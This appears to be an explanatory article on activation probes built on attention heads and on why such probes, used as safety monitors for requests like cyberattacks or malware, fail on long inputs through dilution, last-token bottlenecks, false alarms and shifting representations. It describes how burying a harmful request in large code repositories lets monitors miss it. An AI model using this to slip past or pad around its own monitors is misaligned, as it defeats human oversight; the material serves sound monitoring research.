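# Attention-head probes for reading language models' representations of long texts

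## What a probe reads and what an attention head computes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to read out something the model represents, such as whether a statement is true or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. The language model stays frozen during training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) traces the simplest version, the linear probe, to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio. Probes are appealing largely because they add little computation. The model already computes its activations while processing a text, so a probe adds only a few multiplications, whereas checking the same text with a second language model of similar ability could double the computation.

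A language model produces activations for every token, so a probe on a long text has to turn many activations into one answer. Two kinds of probe do this using attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text. A head-output probe reads the output of one of the model's own attention heads. An attention probe adds a small new attention layer, which researchers train together with the classifier.

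### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network that processes each token separately. Each part adds its result to the vector it receives, so at any depth, the vector at a token's position is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Each vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

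A token's vector can take in content from earlier tokens but not from later ones. The last token is therefore the only position that could, in principle, carry information about the whole text, and many probes read only there. Other probes use pooling, which turns the activations or scores of many tokens into one vector or one score. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) describe the context inside any single activation as compressed and filtered, and argue that pooling recovers signal that no single position retains.

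### One attention head, step by step

The attention part of a layer has several heads that run in parallel. Each head works with short vectors, often 64 or 128 numbers long. Let x_j be the residual-stream vector at token j, and let n be the current token. Head h then does the following.

1. It multiplies residual-stream vectors by three matrices that the model learned during its own training. The current token gets a query, q_n = W_Q x_n. Every token j up to and including n gets a key, k_j = W_K x_j, and a value, v_j = W_V x_j.
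2. It scores each token by the dot product q_n · k_j. (Most implementations also divide by the square root of the vector length, which the example below leaves out.)
3. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, α_j = exp(q_n · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_n · k_m). The weights are positive and sum to one.
4. It takes the weighted average of the values, z_h = Σ_j α_j v_j. This vector is the head output.
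5. It multiplies z_h by an output matrix W_O and adds the result to the residual stream at token n.

Queries and keys settle which tokens the information comes from; values and the output matrix settle what the head moves.

Suppose a head whose vectors each have two numbers processes the three-token text "delete the logs". The current token is "logs", and its query is (2, 1).

| Token | Key | Score | Weight α | Value |
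|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.665 | (3, 0) |
| the | (1, −2) | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 1) |
| logs | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.245 | (1, 2) |

The first number of the head's output is 0.665 × 3 + 0.090 × 0 + 0.245 × 1 = 2.24, and the second is 0.665 × 0 + 0.090 × 1 + 0.245 × 2 = 0.58, so z_h = (2.24, 0.58). Most of z_h comes from "delete". If the residual stream has four numbers and the output matrix has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), the head adds (2.24, 0.58, 2.82, 0) to the vector at "logs".

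Researchers disagree about which of these vectors to call the head's "output". Elhage and colleagues call z_h the "result vector" and keep "output" for the vector after W_O. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, likewise include W_O in their formula for a head. Most people who train probes use z_h, and "head output" means z_h from here on. A linear probe loses nothing by reading z_h, because any weighted sum of the numbers in W_O z_h is also a weighted sum of the numbers in z_h, with different weights. z_h is also much shorter. The probe does need to read the head before the model sums all the heads into the residual stream, because one head's share can't be recovered from the total.

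Even a modest model produces many attention-head outputs at every token. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) covers DeepSeek-7B-Chat, which has 30 layers with 32 heads each. That gives 960 head outputs per token, each a vector of 128 numbers.

### Linear probes and how to count their errors

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. For a vector a, weights w and bias b, the score is s = w · a + b. The logistic function σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) converts the score into a probability p between 0 and 1. With weights (1, −1) and bias −0.5, the head output from the example gets a score of 2.24 − 0.58 − 0.5 = 1.16, which gives a probability of 0.76.

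Training needs labelled examples, with y = 1 for texts that have the property and y = 0 for those that lack it. The logistic loss for one example is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. A probability of 0.76 gives a loss of 0.27 if the label is 1 and 1.43 if it is 0, so confident mistakes produce large losses. An optimiser adjusts w and b to lower the average loss. Activation vectors are long and labelled examples are often few, so a probe can easily fit chance patterns in the training set. Researchers commonly add a penalty on large weights to reduce this risk. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), for example, penalises the sum of the squared weights and uses separate data to tune the strength of the penalty.

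To act on a probability, someone has to choose a threshold, above which the probe flags the text. Suppose a probe for harmful requests sees 1,000 texts (the counts are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The false negative rate is the share of positive examples that the probe misses, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of negative examples that the probe flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. With a lower threshold, the probe catches more of the harmful requests but also flags more of the harmless ones.

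Harmful requests are rare in practice, so even a five per cent false-alarm rate would produce mostly false alarms. Among a million requests of which 100 are harmful, the same probe would raise 80 correct alarms and about 50,000 false ones. This is why Kramár and colleagues, who built probes to catch cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini models, weight false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set the threshold.

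AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a probe separates positive from negative examples without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a harmful text with a harmless one, and the harmful text scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average.

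AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can have a high AUROC on long texts and still miss every harmful one at a threshold chosen on short texts. This could happen if length lowered the scores of all the long texts by the same amount, since their order, and therefore the AUROC, would stay the same.

### Head-output probes and attention probes in one notation

A head-output probe applies the linear classifier to z_h:

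α_j = softmax over j of (q_n · k_j)

p = σ(w · Σ_j α_j v_j + b)

Everything in the first line belongs to the frozen model, and training sets only w and b. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used this construction without the bias in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They joined a question to an answer, took every head's output at the last token, just before the output matrix, and trained a separate probe for each head to tell true answers from false ones. This method produces hundreds of probes to choose from. *HalluTracer* (2026) keeps the head with the highest training AUROC in each layer.

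An attention probe works on the residual-stream vectors x_j of all the tokens, usually at one layer, and weights them itself:

β_j = softmax over j of (u · x_j)

p = σ(w · Σ_j β_j x_j + b)

Here u is a query vector that belongs to the probe, and training sets u, w and b together. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, write the probe this way and use it to predict, before a model starts to answer, how likely the answer is to be wrong. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), by McKenzie and colleagues, has an equivalent formula, which they applied to layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. (Versions with several query vectors exist too.)

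A head-output probe uses the model's own weights α to combine the tokens, while an attention probe uses trained weights β. In the "delete the logs" example, a head-output probe is limited to the model's weights of 0.665 on "delete", 0.090 on "the" and 0.245 on "logs". An attention probe trained to score these tokens 0, 3 and 0 would put 0.91 of its weight on "the", regardless of where the model's heads attend.

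The probe also differs from an attention head in its query. A head computes q_n from the current token, so it can draw on different material when the text ends in a different question. The probe uses the same vector u for every input. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compares this to cross-attention with a single learned query, in which each token gets one score, whereas a head inside the model scores every pair of tokens.

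Each design has a weakness. A head-output probe relies on attention weights the model learned while predicting text, so if no head carries the relevant passage forward to the token where the probe reads, training w and b cannot recover it. An attention probe has access to every position, but it must learn how to weight them from labelled examples alone, and it has more parameters to fit. In a model with the dimensions of DeepSeek-7B-Chat, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers, so an attention probe has 8,193 trained values, compared with 129 for a probe on a single head. However, 960 head-output probes have almost 124,000 in total.

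Simpler pooling rules fit the same notation. Last-token pooling puts all the weight on x_n. Mean pooling gives every token the weight 1/n, as an attention probe does when u is zero. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) treats last-token, mean and attention pooling as interchangeable ways to prepare activations for a classifier. The mean version scores each token before averaging, which for a linear probe gives the same final score as averaging first.

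Researchers use confusingly similar names for the two constructions. "MHA" usually stands for multi-head attention. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, use "Linear Probe MHA" for a classifier on the model's own head outputs. In the same month, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, used "MHA probe" for an added attention layer with up to 35 million trained parameters. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) use both kinds of probe in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*. Their "attention probing" trains a new attention layer, but that layer combines the model's layers at a single token rather than the tokens of a text. Their baseline, labelled "AH", is a head-output probe. Researchers also disagree about where the attention probe came from. Miftakhova and Zaytsev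 credit CH-Wang and colleagues (2024), while Kramár and colleagues and EleutherAI credit Kantamneni and colleagues (2025).

Some detectors described as using attention belong to neither group. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) feeds a classifier quantities computed from the attention weights. Such a classifier receives information about which tokens attend to which, but none of the content that the heads carry.

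### What counts as a long text

Researchers have not agreed on how many tokens make a text long. *ProxyAttn* (2025), a paper on faster attention, not probes, calls inputs of 8,000 tokens "long-context". Kramár and colleagues class attack prompts of under 10,000 tokens as short. Their long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, and Gemini's limit caps them at 1,040,000. A result on "long" inputs can therefore refer to a few thousand tokens or to a hundred times as many, and success at one length is weak evidence of success at the other.

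The task matters as much as the length, because a probe for long attack prompts has to find a small relevant passage and ignore the rest. Kramár and colleagues built their prompts by surrounding a short harmful request with entire code repositories, placing the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. If the request takes up 90 tokens out of 900,000, mean pooling gives it one ten-thousandth of the total weight. This loss of influence is known as dilution.

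Other labels describe a text as a whole. Kramár and colleagues also test conversations that open with harmless or ambiguous questions about security and escalate over several turns, so the intent is clear only from the whole exchange. Sarfati and colleagues use a model's prompt and its written reasoning to estimate whether its final forecast will prove correct. In both cases the evidence may be spread across many sentences, so a probe that relies on the few most striking tokens can discard most of it. Mean pooling is a reasonable first choice for these labels, although it works poorly for finding one request in a code base.

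## Why common probes fail on long inputs

Most probes combine many tokens into one answer by reading only the last token, averaging across tokens, or keeping the highest token score. As a text gets longer, the last token has to represent more information, each passage counts for less in the average, and the highest score is more likely to be high by chance. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but the weight on relevant tokens also shrinks with length unless the probe scores them above the rest by a wider margin than short texts require. Probes can also fail regardless of how they combine tokens, because a model can represent the same statement differently after a conversation than it did at the start.

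### Reading only the last token

A last-token probe works only if the model has moved the relevant content to the end of the text. Models learn to do this when the content helps them predict what comes next, but the property a probe is meant to detect may not help. Suppose a user pastes in a code repository with a request for malware hidden in a comment, then asks an ordinary question about a failing test. To answer, the model needs the test and the functions it calls, not the comment. The vectors at the comment may encode the request clearly while the vector at the last token holds almost none of it.

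Even useful content has to fit into one vector of fixed length. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy of last-token vectors, roughly how much information they carry, for prompts made of labelled example sentences. The entropy rose with the length of the prompt and then levelled off, later in deep layers than in shallow ones. The paper's interpretation is that each layer has a fixed bandwidth and discards or distorts whatever exceeds it. That seems plausible, but examples from a single dataset resemble each other, so the entropy may have levelled off partly because the later examples added little. *Lost in Transmission* (2025) models a similar limit on how much information attention heads can pass to later tokens. It predicts failures on problems that need a lot of this communication, such as working out whether a path connects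 two points in a network. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini did fail on fairly small problems of this kind.

*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proved that different inputs can produce nearly identical vectors at the last token. For example, if positional information fades with distance, the last-token vectors of a text and a copy with its final token repeated get closer as the text grows. Language models often run in 16-bit arithmetic, so past some length the two vectors can round to the same numbers, and no probe reading them could tell the texts apart. The paper also reports that when Gemini 1.5 was asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, it started answering "one" at around 300 digits.

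These are close to worst cases, because strings of identical digits are about as repetitive as a text can be. Gemini did better when ones and zeros alternated. The theorem also concerns the final layer, while many probes read a middle layer. A milder result from the same paper, that the last token can lose sensitivity to particular earlier tokens, probably matters more for ordinary text.

A last-token probe could also do well on texts that end in one kind of token and badly on texts that end in another. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 models lists of worked examples, such as words paired with their antonyms. A linear classifier could identify the task from single tokens throughout the prompt. But the researchers reliably found vectors that made the model perform the task when copied into a prompt without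 examples only at certain tokens, chiefly the colon just before an answer. For two of the 14 tasks, both of which involved counting, even the colon's vector recovered less than half of the accuracy the model had with 32 examples, perhaps because counting needs information from many positions at once.

### Averaging over the tokens

Mean pooling avoids the bottleneck because it averages over every position, including those in the relevant passage, but the longer the text, the more the other tokens dilute that passage's signal. Suppose a linear probe gives each token of a 200-token harmful passage a score of 5 and every other token a score of −1, and flags a text if the average is above zero. In a 300-token text, the average is (200 × 5 − 100) / 300 = 3. It falls to zero at 1,200 tokens and to −0.9988 at a million.

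Lowering the threshold for long texts doesn't solve the problem. In a million tokens, the passage raises the average by only 0.0012 compared with a harmless text (6 × 200 / 1,000,000). Two harmless repositories could easily differ by more than that because one has more networking code. The AUROC then also falls towards 0.5, which no choice of threshold can change.

Dilution does less harm where the evidence is spread out. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes in 1,024 image captions and averaged its final-layer vectors over the 128 tokens it generated. They checked whether captions with similar vectors belonged to similar images. The averaged vectors matched the images better than the vector of any single generated token did, and better than max or attention pooling. Averaging over the prompt's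 tokens gave an alignment score of 0.184, about as good as a single late prompt token, compared with 0.410 for the averaged generated text. One likely reason is that early prompt tokens come before most of the caption, so their vectors contain little information about it. Wang and colleagues trained no probes, but their result suggests that mean pooling suits a model's long answer better than a user's long input.

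### Taking the maximum

When one short passage decides the label, a probe can score every token and keep the highest score, which filler can't dilute. But every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If only one harmless token in a million exceeded the threshold and tokens were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless tokens would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, or about 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 63% for a million.

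Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so false alarms aren't independent and tend to come in runs. If each run covered 50 tokens and the overall rate stayed at one in a million, a million-token text would have only about a 2% chance of containing a false alarm. The chance could also be higher than independence would imply, because long texts often include material that was absent from the probe's training data, such as log files or compressed scripts, and the false positive rate on this material could be far above one in a million. Finding the real rate requires running the probe on long harmless texts.

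Raising the threshold makes the probe miss more harmful passages. To bring the chance of a false alarm on a million-token input back to 0.1%, the rate per token would have to be one in a billion, assuming tokens are independent. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, the threshold has to rise from 4.75 to 6.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the probe then misses every harmful passage whose highest token score falls between the two. Kramár and colleagues found both kinds of failure on Gemini. Mean-pooled and attention probes trained on short prompts missed most long attacks, while some max-based probes flagged a large share of harmless long prompts.

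Max pooling also needs a probe that gives sensible scores at every position. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted a direction at the last token, used it to score all the tokens and took the maximum. This did worse than reading the last token alone in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC for truthfulness. The paper attributes the loss to fitting the direction at one position and scoring with it at others. It did not test max pooling with directions fitted on all positions, so its result is weak evidence about that case.

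*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) got better results with a different kind of maximum. It took the largest value in each dimension across the token vectors, so the pooled vector could combine values from several tokens. On sentences about companies' environmental, social and governance records, this worked best for the social and governance topics, while the last token worked best for the environmental one. But a single sentence has few tokens that could produce a high value by chance, so these results don't show how well the method would work on long texts.

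### Softmax weights and the margin they need

An attention probe can behave like mean pooling or almost like a maximum, depending on how far apart its scores are. Let a relevant passage have r tokens in a text of n tokens, and let each of its tokens have an attention score that is m higher than the score of every other token. The passage's share of the weight is then

r·eᵐ / (r·eᵐ + n − r)

With r = 200 relevant tokens and a score margin of m = 4, each relevant token gets e⁴ ≈ 54.6 times the weight of an ordinary one, so the passage weighs as much as about 10,920 ordinary tokens. It gets 86% of the total weight in a 2,000-token text, where there are 1,800 other tokens, but only 1% in a million-token text, where there are 999,800.

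| Tokens in the text | Passage's weight under mean pooling | Passage's weight under softmax, margin of 4 | Margin needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10% | 86% | 2.2 |
| 20,000 | 1% | 36% | 4.6 |
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 1% | 8.5 |

The margin needed for half the weight is ln((n − r) / r), so it grows slowly, with the logarithm of the length. The design of an attention probe allows a margin of 8.5, but training on short texts does little to produce one. At 2,000 tokens, widening the margin from 4 to 8.5 raises the passage's share of the weight from 86% to 99.8%, which hardly changes the loss.

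The model's own heads also use softmax, so the same arithmetic applies to a head-output probe. But developers train many models on long texts, where attending to one distant passage improves the model's predictions only if the head's margin is wide enough. A head-output probe uses the outputs of these trained heads, so it benefits from that training without repeating it.

Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, measured how text length affects attention-head outputs, although they trained no probes. They tracked one number in the first-layer attention outputs of Llama-3.2-1B, before the output matrix, over 100 texts at each length. The number varied less between texts as the texts got longer. For random tokens without positional information, its standard deviation fell roughly as 1/√n, as expected for an average of n independent values.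 It also clearly fell for ordinary sentences. At the 1/√n rate, making texts 100 times as long would cut the standard deviation to a tenth. The scores of a probe on head outputs would then bunch together on long texts, and a threshold chosen on short texts would no longer fit. This effect is probably strongest for heads that spread their attention widely, but a first-layer measurement doesn't show how much it affects the heads that people would choose for a probe.

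The same researchers trained one-layer models on sequences of up to 16 tokens and tested them on longer ones. When the task was to find the largest item, accuracy fell from 99.6% at 16 tokens to 44% at 4,096. Rescaling the attention outputs to a steadier range raised accuracy at 4,096 tokens only to 49%, so shrinking variance explains at most part of the failure.

Distance can also change which token a head scores highest. Many models encode position by rotating pairs of numbers in each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position, a method called rotary position embedding. The score between two tokens therefore depends on the distance between them as well as their content. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) shows that distance alone can reverse a ranking, so that a head whose query represents "country" scores "France" above "chair" at one distance and below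 it at another. Adjusting the fastest-rotating components, without further training, raised accuracy on long-text tasks by up to 20 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 25 for Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that the effect matters in practice. It mainly affects head-output probes. An attention probe that scores tokens by u · x_j applies no rotation, so distance affects its scores only through what the model's heads have already added to x_j.

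### Length and competing content

The table above gives every irrelevant token the same low score. In real texts, some of the irrelevant material resembles the relevant passage, and a few near-copies can take more weight than thousands of unrelated tokens. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) model the scores of N competing tokens as random draws from a normal distribution. The highest score tends to rise with N, and they prove that the relevant item's margin must grow at least as fast as √(log N) to keep accuracy high. N counts only the tokens with a realistic chance of competing, which may be a small part of the text. This requirement is weaker than the logarithmic one in the table because it covers only the risk that a single competitor outscores the relevant item, not the combined weight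 of many weak competitors.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tried to separate the effect of competition from that of length. Each text contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. Liu filled the rest with neutral material (random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence) or with competing statements of the same form about randomly chosen nouns. The model Qwen2.5-1.5B was at least 96% accurate with neutral filler at lengths up to 32,000 tokens, but between 11% and 21% accurate with competing statements at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

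Much of this damage came from contradictions. Because Liu drew the nouns at random, some of the competing statements gave the river a different code, and one such statement multiplied the loss by between 9 and 110 across the five models in the study. A text with several codes for the river has no clear right answer, so the models' frequent errors are expected. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens without a contradiction, accuracy was 97% or higher. Every text of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one contradiction, so the experiment can't show how statements that are merely similar affect accuracy at those lengths. Length alone could also lower accuracy, as when 4,096 tokens of blank space cut the same model's score on multiple-choice exam questions from 59% to 36%.

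Liu's more useful result for probes is that the loss tracks attention to the relevant statement more closely than it tracks length. Liu picked the eight heads that attended most to the statement in a short text and measured the share of their attention it received in longer ones. This share explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. These are correlations from one synthetic task and models of at most 3 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 0.35. Neutral filler caused almost no loss at 32,000 tokens, so the heads presumably kept at least that share on the statement. Doing so at that length for a statement of about a dozen tokens takes a margin of around 7, well above what training a probe on 2,000-token texts requires.

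In an attention probe, relevant tokens compete for attention weight with any other tokens the probe's query scores highly. There are many such tokens when a malware request is hidden in a collection of security-testing tools, but very few when it is hidden in a novel. Results on one kind of filler may therefore be a poor guide to results on another, even at the same length.

### When the representation itself changes

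With dilution, the vectors still contain the relevant information, but pooling loses it. Probes can also fail because the vectors themselves change, so that a direction that separated true from false in short texts no longer does. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

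They collected yes/no questions with known answers, balanced between yes and no. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and read the residual stream at the answer token. They trained a linear probe on these vectors to tell factual from non-factual answers, using only generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They then applied the probe at successive points in a conversation, both to generic questions left out of training and to questions about the conversation's own topic.

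The margin score used to summarise the results is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the non-factual one, summed over all questions. If the factual answer scores 3 and the non-factual one −2, the question contributes 5. If a conversation moves these scores to −1 and 2, the question contributes −3, because the probe now scores the non-factual answer higher.

Such a probe might have learned which answer the model is expected to give, which is usually also the factual one. To check this, Lampinen and colleagues told the model it was "opposite day" and it should reverse all its answers. After a few exchanges the margin turned negative, so the probe had at least partly learned the expected answer. For the main experiments, they added opposite-day examples with the true labels to the training data to find a direction that tracked the facts in both settings.

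Even this more robust probe reversed in two test conversations. One was about whether the model is conscious, and in the other the model made claims about the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. In both, the probe's margin became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation but stayed roughly the same for generic questions. The model's own answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% with no conversation to 0% after it, while its accuracy on generic factual questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

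Gemma had not taken part in either conversation. The researchers had pasted in the text, although a live version of the consciousness conversation gave similar results. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the role the model is playing, and prefer this explanation to a change in its beliefs.

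Pooling can't explain the reversal, because the probe read a single token. Length probably doesn't explain it either, since a few turns were enough to flip the margin, while a science-fiction story barely moved it even though the researchers had asked for ten pages. Long conversations cause problems for probes here mainly because they give the model more chances to take on a role.

The evidence comes from a small number of conversations. It is also debatable whether claims about a model's consciousness should be called "factual", though this is less of a problem for the chakra questions. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion one, so it may grow with model size. All of these results come from the residual stream. Heads compute their values from the residual stream, so a head-output probe could reverse in the same way, but the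 experiments did not include one.

Better pooling can reduce dilution, but it doesn't help when a direction's meaning has changed. Training the probe on the kinds of conversation it will be used on can address this, but the benefit may not extend to other kinds. In the opposite-day examples, training on one kind of reversal did not prevent errors on another.

### Missing or merely unread

A probe can fail on a long text because the activations lack the information or because the probe misses it. The cause is easier to identify when the relevant passage opens the text, because later tokens can't affect the vectors of earlier ones. A harmful request at the start of a million-token prompt therefore has the same vectors, apart from rounding, as it would have alone. If a residual-stream probe catches the request alone but misses it when a code base follows, the pooling is at fault. A miss is harder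 to diagnose when the request comes at the end, because the preceding code may have changed its vectors.

In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested what information about a long input survives at the last token. They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B either 100 pairs of random strings or 30 documents, along with a question that only one of the items answered. For each layer, they trained a linear probe on the last token's vector to predict the position of the relevant item. With the random strings, there was always a layer whose probe found the item almost perfectly, even when the model's answer was wrong. With the documents, the best layer's probe was also more accurate than the model's answers. Probes could locate items in the middle of the input only at later layers. In further tests with 35 to 50 documents, the models answered correctly less often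 for positions that the probes identified best at later layers.

The paper's phrase for this, "know but don't tell", slightly overstates what the models know. Picking one of 100 positions is easier than reproducing a random string, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that locating an item is different from being able to use it. Their prompts also specified which item to look for, which made its location useful information to carry to the last token. When a malware request is hidden in a long text, no instruction tells the model to look for it, so the last token may hold much less information about it.

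*TransMem* (2026) is based on the view that the vectors near the end of a long text don't fully retain its content, and it trains an extra module to draw on selected vectors from earlier positions. An attention probe also reads earlier positions directly, while a head-output probe at the last token depends on what the model's attention heads move to that position.

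## Training probes on the model's own attention-head outputs

Training a head-output probe mostly means finding the right head. Llama-2-7B, for example, has 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers), and for a given label, probes on many of them may do no better than guessing. Researchers usually fit a small probe to every head and keep the few that do best on held-out examples. Li and colleagues did this in *Inference-Time Intervention*, and later work mostly copies their procedure with small changes. Probing head outputs is still less common than probing the residual stream, which *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper describing a system for running probes on live models, calls the standard place to read.

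### The procedure

1. Collect labelled texts and divide them into training, validation and test sets, keeping texts that share a source in the same set.
2. Choose the token at which to read, usually the last one.
3. Run each text through the frozen model and record every head's output z_h at that token. In each layer, the 32 outputs sit side by side in one vector of 4,096 numbers, which is the input to the output matrix. It is enough to copy that vector and cut it into pieces of 128.
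4. Fit one logistic regression per head on the training set, with a penalty on large weights. The 1,024 probes have 132,096 trained values in total.
5. Rank the heads by accuracy or AUROC on the validation set.
6. Join the outputs of the best few heads into one longer vector and fit a final probe to it, or simply keep the best head.
7. Measure the final probe once on the test set.

Li and colleagues took their texts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and false answers, which gave 5,918 question–answer pairs. They randomly assigned four fifths of the pairs to the training set and the rest to the validation set. Answers to the same question could therefore end up in both sets, which probably made the validation accuracies a little too high.

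In LLaMA-7B, probes on many heads did no better than chance. The best probe, on the 18th head in the 14th layer, classified 83.3% of the validation pairs correctly. (About 56% of the answers are false, so always predicting "false" would get about 56%.) A single probe on all 1,024 head outputs joined together reached 84.4%, about one point more. The other heads may still hold useful information that this probe missed, because a probe with 131,072 weights and fewer than 5,000 training pairs can easily overfit.

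Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, combined heads more selectively. They had 41 training datasets, each with its own validation set of 100 examples. For each validation set, they took the one or two most accurate heads. They then removed duplicates, leaving at most 82 heads, and joined the outputs. Taking more heads per dataset slightly lowered the accuracy on new tasks.

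### How luck inflates the best head

Selecting the best of 1,024 heads on a small validation set partly selects for luck. Suppose no head carries any information about the label and the validation set has 100 examples, half of them positive. Each head then gets about 50 right, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5. A particular head has about a 0.0009 chance of getting 66 or more right. With 1,024 independent heads, the expected number that do so is 1,024 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.9, and the best head's accuracy is about 66% on average, which would look like a weak signal to someone who saw only that head.

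A larger validation set shrinks the effect. The highest of 1,024 independent draws from a bell curve lies about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean on average:

| Validation examples | Standard deviation of one head's accuracy | Best of 1,024 useless heads |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 66% |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 58% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 55% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 52% |

Real heads aren't independent, since they all work from the same residual stream. If 1,024 heads behaved like 100 independent ones, the best would reach between 62% and 63% by chance on 100 examples. But researchers often choose other settings as well as the head. Trying three tokens and five penalty strengths for each head gives 15,360 candidates. If these were all useless and independent, the best would score about 70%.

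The best head's score is inflated even when the heads carry a signal. If every head had a true accuracy of 70%, the top scorer would still get about 84% on 100 examples.

More validation data makes researchers more likely to pick a good head, and a separate test set gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen head's accuracy. The useless head that scored 66% would get about 50% on fresh examples. With 1,000 of them, its score would fall between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. This works only if researchers don't use the test set to choose the head, the token, the penalty or the threshold. If they have too few labels for three separate sets, they can use cross-validation, but they have to repeat the whole search for heads in each round. If they choose the heads once on all the data and cross-validate only the final probe, the accuracy estimate will again be biased upward.

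Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Activations as Features*, made this error openly. They fitted one probe per head to predict the scores that human graders gave to school essays, tested the probes on essays written for an assignment left out of training, and reported the head that did best on those test essays. For Qwen3-8B, the average agreement with the graders was 0.654, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.597 for the best earlier scoring system. They acknowledge that this comparison doesn't show their method is better. A bigger problem than luck may be that searching on the test essays also finds heads that happen to suit the new assignment, which nobody could do for an assignment whose essays had no grades yet.

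Luck can't explain the 83.3% accuracy that Li and colleagues found, because it adds only a few points with almost 1,200 validation pairs. Liu and colleagues chose heads using sets of just 100 examples, so some of those heads probably scored well by luck. But they measured accuracy on eight datasets from tasks they hadn't used to choose the heads, so bad choices would have lowered their results.

### Where to read and how much to store

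The simplest choice is to read the head's output at the last token of the text, as Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did. Another option is to append a question or instruction and read at its end. The head's query then comes from a token that follows the instruction, so the head may attend to different parts of the text. Chi and colleagues ended each input with a request to evaluate the essay for a particular quality, such as its organisation. When they left out this request, the average agreement with graders for Llama-2-7B fell from 0.652 to 0.541. Leaving out the assignment text instead lowered it only to 0.576. These figures are all inflated because the heads were chosen on the test essays, but the same inflation affects each figure, so the drop is probably real.

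Appending a question takes little compute, even after a very long text, if the system has kept the keys and values it computed for the text. The model then needs to process only the added tokens. It can do this on a separate copy of the context, so that the question doesn't affect the reply to the user.

A probe can also score every token as the model writes its answer, so a harmful answer can be stopped partway. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) scores conversations token by token to catch requests about chemical and biological weapons, although it uses the attention output of whole layers rather than single heads. Scoring every token gives the probe many more chances to raise a false alarm, as max pooling does.

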